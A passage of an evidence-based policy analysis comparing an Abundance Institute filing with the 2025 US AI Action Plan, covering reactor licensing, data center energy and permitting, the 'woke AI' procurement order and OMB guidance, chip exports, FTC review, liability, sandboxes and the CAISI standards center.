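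Chilson and Smith wrote that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 "explicitly excludes" small and safe reactors. The Act's definition covers equipment that the commission has determined, by rule, to use nuclear material in amounts that matter for national security or in a way that affects public health and safety. It does not mention size. A very small reactor might fall outside it, but the Act gives the commission the job of judging whether the reactor is safe.

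Louisiana, Florida and Arizona were also suing by May 2025, when a judge put the case on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red States' Suit Over Nuclear Reactor License Costs Put on Hold* (2025). When the plan appeared, the case was paused until 29 September, and the parties had told the judge they had found options for a "mutually agreeable resolution", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025).

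The small reactors that made progress in 2026 took other routes. The Department of Energy fast-tracked Last Energy's pilot reactor at Texas A&M University, and the company hoped to power the campus grid as soon as mid-2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Nuclear Startup to Deploy Pilot Microreactor at Texas A&M Campus* (2025). The department approved the reactor's safety analysis in October 2026, leaving one more review before startup, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026).

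The NRC also kept issuing permits. In September it approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee, as Rowe reported in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (2026). In November the NRC (2026) announced its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor design. That permit is for a project by the chemical company Dow and the startup X-energy, according to the Texas Tribune's *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas* (2026). Chilson and Smith had portrayed the NRC as an obstacle to this kind of reactor. By 2026, however, it was under presidential orders to encourage nuclear power, and in September it proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Even with a construction permit, a reactor's owner still needs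 an operating license before the reactor can supply electricity.

### Smith's verdict and the objections

In FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan*, Smith said it was important not to let companies "get away with anything", but he expected the environmental trade-offs to be "short term". Overall, he thought the plan was right to make it easier to build quickly and to use the existing system more efficiently. He liked the grid management technologies and the use of backup power, and said the grid measures hit "all the right notes". His only reservation was that the plan did not mention off-grid data centers, which surprised him. These data centers buy power directly from a supplier and bypass the local utility.

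The critics in the same article worried mostly about the effects on areas near the new data centers. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that data centers were draining local water supplies and returning the water polluted, and that the gas plants and diesel generators beside them were fouling the air. Sara Enright of Consumer Reports saw no reason to give the industry "a free pass" from clean air and water laws. The plan suggested a nationwide permit that would let developers build in wetlands and other protected waters without notifying the government first. The Southern Environmental Law Center told Plautz and Marshall that the plan could make it harder for communities to get information about nearby data centers.

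These effects are hard to describe as "short term". Plautz and Marshall reported that a new gas plant would take at least five years to build because of supply backlogs, so one ordered in 2025 would open around 2030 and could then run for decades. Smith's forecast is more plausible for diesel generators and temporary turbines, which a data center may stop using once it has a proper grid connection, but the plan set no deadline for that connection.

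The other main complaint was about household bills. The Climate Action Campaign, in *CAC on the Trump Administration's Irresponsible AI Action Plan* (2025), warned of a strained grid and higher bills. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen said that AI developers were rich enough to pay for their own power and should not "socialize their costs". Semafor noted that, the day before the plan came out, PJM had reported a 22 percent rise in costs that would eventually reach consumers.

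That number came from an auction in PJM's capacity market for the year starting in June 2026. Capacity is only one part of a bill, and PJM expected the result to raise some customers' bills by 1 to 5 percent. The result supports both sides, because data centers were raising demand, as Slocum feared, and new plants were not connecting fast enough to meet it, which was Chilson and Smith's complaint about PJM.

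Off-grid power would protect other customers from some of these costs. By August 2026 the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, had backed a similar idea. Its *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* argues that data centers should "build, bring, or buy" their own power and pay for the infrastructure that serves them. The July 2025 permitting order had already gone some way toward this, since it covers generating equipment built mainly to serve a data center. Off-grid gas turbines may keep neighbors' bills down, but they still pollute the local air. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls for a ban on off-grid generation and would approve a data center only if it bought new, local, zero-emission power for every hour of the day.

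### Wind and solar

Chilson and Smith called for permitting reform to "enable all energy sources". The plan is narrower and does not mention wind or solar. It would prioritize grid connections for "reliable, dispatchable" sources, meaning plants that can produce on demand, and it names geothermal energy, fission and fusion as the new technologies to embrace. The permitting order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources".

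Data centers need power at night, when solar panels produce none, which is a reason to favor such plants. But nuclear and advanced geothermal plants were years away in 2025, and wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new generation in 2024, according to government figures cited by Plautz and Marshall. Rob Gramlich of the research firm Grid Strategies welcomed the plan's efficiency measures but warned that favoring fossil fuels in the connection queue could cause "market distortion" and slow the growth of supply.

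Other federal decisions that month were hostile to renewable energy. A new budget law cut tax credits for wind and solar, and BloombergNEF predicted that the cuts would reduce the wind, solar and storage added nationwide through 2030 by 117 GW. That is more than four times what Texas added in Chilson and Smith's example. On the day the plan was released, the Energy Department withdrew a conditional loan for Grain Belt Express, a long power line meant to carry renewable energy from the Great Plains to eastern cities. Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, called the administration's actions "fundamentally counter-abundance".

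The March filing gave Smith good grounds for making the same criticism. Its model grid had grown mainly through wind, solar and batteries, and its reading list includes an Abundance Institute paper on using cheap solar hardware. Yet the filing's own list of projects for priority permits names nuclear, oil, gas and hydrogen, and covers wind and solar only by the phrase "any fuel source". Smith's published comments to FedScoop do not mention the omission, and on the panel Chilson passed when the host invited him to speak about energy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank, called more directly for general rules, arguing that permitting reform should be "broad-based", with major changes to the underlying environmental laws for every industry.

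## Federal direction of AI: bias rules, exports and agencies

Oremus reported in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (2025) that Chilson's only worry before the plan came out was that an order on "woke AI" would set overly detailed rules for how companies' models should handle politics.

### What counts as "Woke AI"

Chilson agreed that there was a problem. Earlier in 2025 he had defined "Woke AI" as a generative AI system that someone has deliberately manipulated so that its outputs, on average, favor or exclude a particular political or cultural viewpoint. "On average" matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single slanted answer proves little. "Deliberately" excludes slant that a model merely picks up from its training data. The definition covers manipulation in favor of the right as well as the left. Chilson conceded that "propaganda"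 was more precise but kept "woke" because it was more provocative. He didn't mind developers building values into a model as long as they disclosed them.

The plan recommended that the government contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". On the panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Chilson took "top-down" to mean that the administration objected to developers "putting their thumb on the scale", not to the general bias that comes from a data set. He said that eliminating all bias "just isn't possible", but that deliberate bias is easier to fix because it often comes from the developer's written instructions to the model.

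Chilson's definition fits DeepSeek best. The Chinese company's models refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or Taiwanese independence. The Communist Party dislikes both topics, so the refusals are unlikely to be accidental.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more complicated case. In May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said a rogue employee had added unauthorized instructions, so the manipulation was deliberate, though apparently not by the company. In July, after xAI had told Grok to put "truth-seeking" ahead of political correctness, it produced antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "mecha-Hitler", which the company presumably didn't want.

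Chilson's most notorious example was Google's Gemini, which drew Black, Asian and Native American people when users asked for Vikings, Nazis or America's Founding Fathers. Google apologized and said this was an unintended result of trying to appeal to users around the world. Image generators often reproduce ethnic and gender stereotypes from their data, and a developer who corrects for that makes a deliberate, top-down change. The distinction between the two kinds of bias is therefore less clear than Chilson made it sound.

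Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia told Oremus that developers can try to remove bias by limiting the training data, paying people to rate answers for neutrality, or writing explicit instructions. All three can make a model less useful or less accurate. Chilson's point about easy fixes applies mainly to written instructions, which a developer can read and delete. What counts as a neutral answer is also unclear. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence gave the example of a chatbot that looks for the middle ground on gun control. A Texan might find its answer liberal, a New Yorker conservative, and someone in France radical.

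### The procurement order

On 23 July Chilson said on the panel that the administration could pursue some of its goals constitutionally, but that there were also "some very unconstitutional ways" to do so. The next day, after reading the procurement order, he told Oremus that his concerns had been "overblown" and that the order would be "straightforward to comply with". He told Reason that the order's principles apply only to models the government buys, which "solves most of the concerns everyone was worried about".

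The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
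- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception for visible judgments is close to Chilson's position. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor that breaches its contract and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time may lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

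Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the order is not neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning ideas and no right-leaning ones. The text supports him. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that distort AI, and all three of its examples of faulty models lean left. It does not mention Grok's antisemitic output from only weeks earlier. At the signing Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" would also cover a right-wing model, but a procurement officer reading the order would learn to look for left-wing ones.

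Jain and Chilson held similar views of the law. Jain said the government generally can't censor viewpoints but has some freedom to set standards for what it buys, as long as its restrictions on speech relate to how it will use the product. An agency could easily justify requiring accurate answers from a chatbot that explains benefits, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on any mention of systemic racism.

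The R Street Institute, which shares Chilson's free-market outlook, also thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely. But it noted that "top-down" and "bias", the terms that had reassured Chilson, have no formal definition, so this administration and later ones could interpret them as they liked. It said that letting the government decide what counts as ideological bias, even only for contracts, could set "a dangerous precedent". R Street also worried that the order would distract from state laws like Colorado's, which apply to private AI systems whether or not the government buys them.

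Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked whether a developer who tries to stop a system from discriminating in hiring or housing would now lose federal contracts for being "woke". Chilson's distinction doesn't answer that question, because reducing discrimination usually requires deliberate intervention.

Limiting the rules to government purchases may also protect private users less than Chilson suggested. The federal government is one of the country's largest potential AI customers, and RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) argued that its choices would shape how the whole market values accuracy and neutrality. Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported that some experts feared a chilling effect on free speech. The effect on private users depends largely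 on how companies comply. Writing separate instructions for government customers costs little and need not affect anyone else. Retraining a model for one customer is expensive, so a company that did so would probably sell the retrained model to everyone.

### The budget office's guidance

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) came out on 11 December, three weeks late. It repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI", which partly addresses Jain's objection.

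Agencies must ask vendors for only four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for a model's instructions, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of governments other than the federal one. The bias tests are therefore optional, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors had to measure and disclose political bias. Chilson was right that the order would be easy to comply with, since large developers already publish much of what agencies must request.

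The guidance was even less strict for companies with existing contracts. Agencies were to add the new terms to those contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. That contract could run until spring 2027 without the new terms.

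Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined other groups in warning OMB that the government's use of Grok violated the order. They cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" and its repetition of Holocaust denial arguments. OSTP director Michael Kratsios had told senators that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Two weeks after that deadline, Hickok wrote that the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform used by more than 3 million people. The guidance exempts national security systems, so it may not apply to some of that use. She also objected that vendors could evaluate their own models and that complaints usually went to the vendor rather than the government.

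This leniency supports Chilson's view that the order was no great threat to AI companies. It also fits Jain's suspicion that officials would worry only about left-leaning bias, but the Grok case alone can't prove that without evidence that officials treated a comparable left-leaning model more harshly. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Exports and industrial policy

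Chilson saw the plan's export policy as one of its sharpest breaks with the Biden administration. Biden's "diffusion rule", issued in January 2025, would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. Chilson called it "kind of an anti-diffusion rule" and said it covered many friends and allies, who would have had to "beg for chips from America". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The plan instead proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Chilson approved because he thought China would supply those countries if the United States did not. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute also welcomed the emphasis on diplomacy, since American AI companies need foreign markets.

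Chilson overstated the change when he said the plan took "the exact opposite position" from the diffusion rule. The same pillar of the plan proposes tracking the location of advanced chips, monitoring buyers more closely and placing new controls on components of chip-making machines. It would also threaten allies with tariffs if they sold rivals what America would not. Janet Egan told him on the panel that she expected strict controls on chips to continue while exports of other technology grew. She considered chips the advantage that America and its allies could most easily defend.

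Chilson's own reservation was that the method looked like "managed trade". Under the plan, groups of companies propose export packages and the Commerce Department selects among them. Five other bodies, including the Export-Import Bank and the State Department, then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements. An order signed the same day set this up as the American AI Exports Program, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Chilson saw "a lot of potential for micromanagement" and said the approach was not laissez-faire "by any means". A company with a good product but no partners might struggle to take part, although it could still sell abroad on its own.

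Reason took this kind of objection much further, applying it to the plan's domestic spending. It saw no need for a federal research strategy to guide public investment when private investors had put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. As a cautionary example, it cited Intel, a struggling chip maker to which the Biden administration promised $19 billion in March 2024. Intel's share price then fell so far that a Taiwanese rival considered buying the company.

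Intel is a good argument against rescuing weak companies, but much of the plan's research money would go to other things. Private investors have little reason to pay for basic science or shared laboratories whose benefits they can't keep for themselves. Tim Fist praised the plan's support for "focused research organizations", which give teams of scientists and engineers long-term funding so they don't have to spend half their time applying for grants. On the panel, Chilson didn't object to the research spending, and he and Smith had asked for public resources to help AI developers, including a government repository of training data.

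### The Federal Trade Commission

The plan called for the government to review every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for the government to review all the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, to change or cancel those that burden AI. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) described this as a chance at a clean slate for companies caught in a Biden-era crackdown.

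Chilson, who used to work at the FTC, read the instruction as a repudiation of the agency's previous leadership. He noted that it targeted legal theories as well as cases, so an investigation that did no harm itself could still be a problem if its reasoning might hurt other companies later. He was "not really sure" what would follow. All the major technology companies were under some FTC consent order, he said, so a great deal could be open to review, but the current commission was not especially friendly to them.

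One result came in December 2025, when the commission canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In the original case, the commission had held Rytr responsible for what its users might do. In March, Chilson and Smith had argued against that kind of liability.

### Liability, federal rules, sandboxes and data

Chilson and Smith wanted liability to rest on the businesses that deploy a model because its developer can't foresee every use. They argued that a developer who fears lawsuits will restrict what the model can do and which viewpoints its answers can include. They asked the FTC and the Justice Department to distinguish developers from deployers, and wanted the Justice Department to intervene in suitable lawsuits. They also wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to regulate only applications in their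 own fields.

The plan addresses this only through the FTC review. The argument is strongest when a deployer has changed a model or used it in a way its developer never intended. It is weaker when the model was faulty from the start and the deployer could not inspect it. It also does not help with a company like xAI, which both develops Grok and offers it to the public.

Chilson and Smith wanted the White House to control new AI rules before agencies adopted them. Every proposed rule would go to the Vice President's office and to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that already reviews major regulations. Reviewers would weigh each rule's costs and benefits using eleven questions about innovation, safety, national security and simplicity. Only one question is directly about whether the rule would reduce a significant risk, while most of the others are about its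 possible costs or drawbacks. The AI Action Plan concentrated on existing rules instead. OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal those that unnecessarily hindered AI, and OSTP would ask the public which federal regulations were hindering it.

OSTP issued its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* in September 2025. Several of the Abundance Institute's allies responded, including the R Street Institute, the Reason Foundation (*Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2025) and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (*CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*). The Abundance Institute is not known to have responded, though the government's docket may contain a comment that the institute did not publicize. It would be surprising if the institute did not respond, because the request dealt with one of the main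 subjects of its March filing.

Chilson and Smith proposed a regulatory sandbox in which agencies would temporarily relax some rules for companies testing AI products. They modeled it partly on a Utah program. A central office would decide which companies could join, match each with the relevant agencies, help negotiate the agreements and monitor the tests. It would then recommend permanent changes to the law. This would be useful for a product that falls under several regulators. But the office would also act as a "pro-innovation advocate" for the companies it monitored, which may make it slow to report that a test has gone badly. The sandboxes in the AI Action Plan have no central office to negotiate for companies.

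The plan and the filing both called for more government data for AI, but focused on different kinds. Chilson and Smith complained that existing programs concentrated on structured statistics, which are expensive to prepare, and neglected text, images and audio. They wanted a government-wide inventory and repository of this unstructured material, and a large effort to digitize the National Archives. They also wanted to bar federal websites from blocking automated data collection. In the copy kept by AGORA, the plan proposes quality standards for scientific data and secure access to restricted federal data, including a portal for one of the programs the filing had criticized for its narrow focus.

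The closest match is a requirement that federally funded researchers disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work. Chilson and Smith would have gone further and required open publication of all government-funded research and its data, including clinical studies. They did not explain how that would work for patients' medical records.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The last request concerned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the standards agency NIST to test advanced models. Chilson and Smith wanted the government to rename it the "AI Standards Institute", depoliticize it and fold it back into NIST's general structure. They argued that standards bodies lose authority when they make controversial policy decisions that belong to elected officials.

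The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The plan then made it more prominent, giving it a part in sixteen recommended actions. CAISI would test leading American models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and help set security standards for military data centers. Chilson said on the panel that the center was "clearly sticking around" and would have a lot of work to do. He didn't mention that he and Smith had asked for something more modest. Fist said the center had around 20 people and "a shoestring budget".

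Most of this is technical work, which suits a standards body, but some of it is political. The plan would have CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and have NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Testing whether a model will discuss Tiananmen Square is fairly objective, but removing words from a technical guide because the administration dislikes them is the kind of political decision that Chilson and Smith wanted to keep away from standards bodies. Jessica Brandt called it "a little bit ironic" to promote free speech with a government list of banned words. R Street reported that two of the three terms, "misinformation" and "climate change", weren't in the guide.

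Government interest in testing models kept growing. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary review process for certain AI models, partly to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance expressed relief that AI companies, unlike drug makers, would not need approval before releasing a product.
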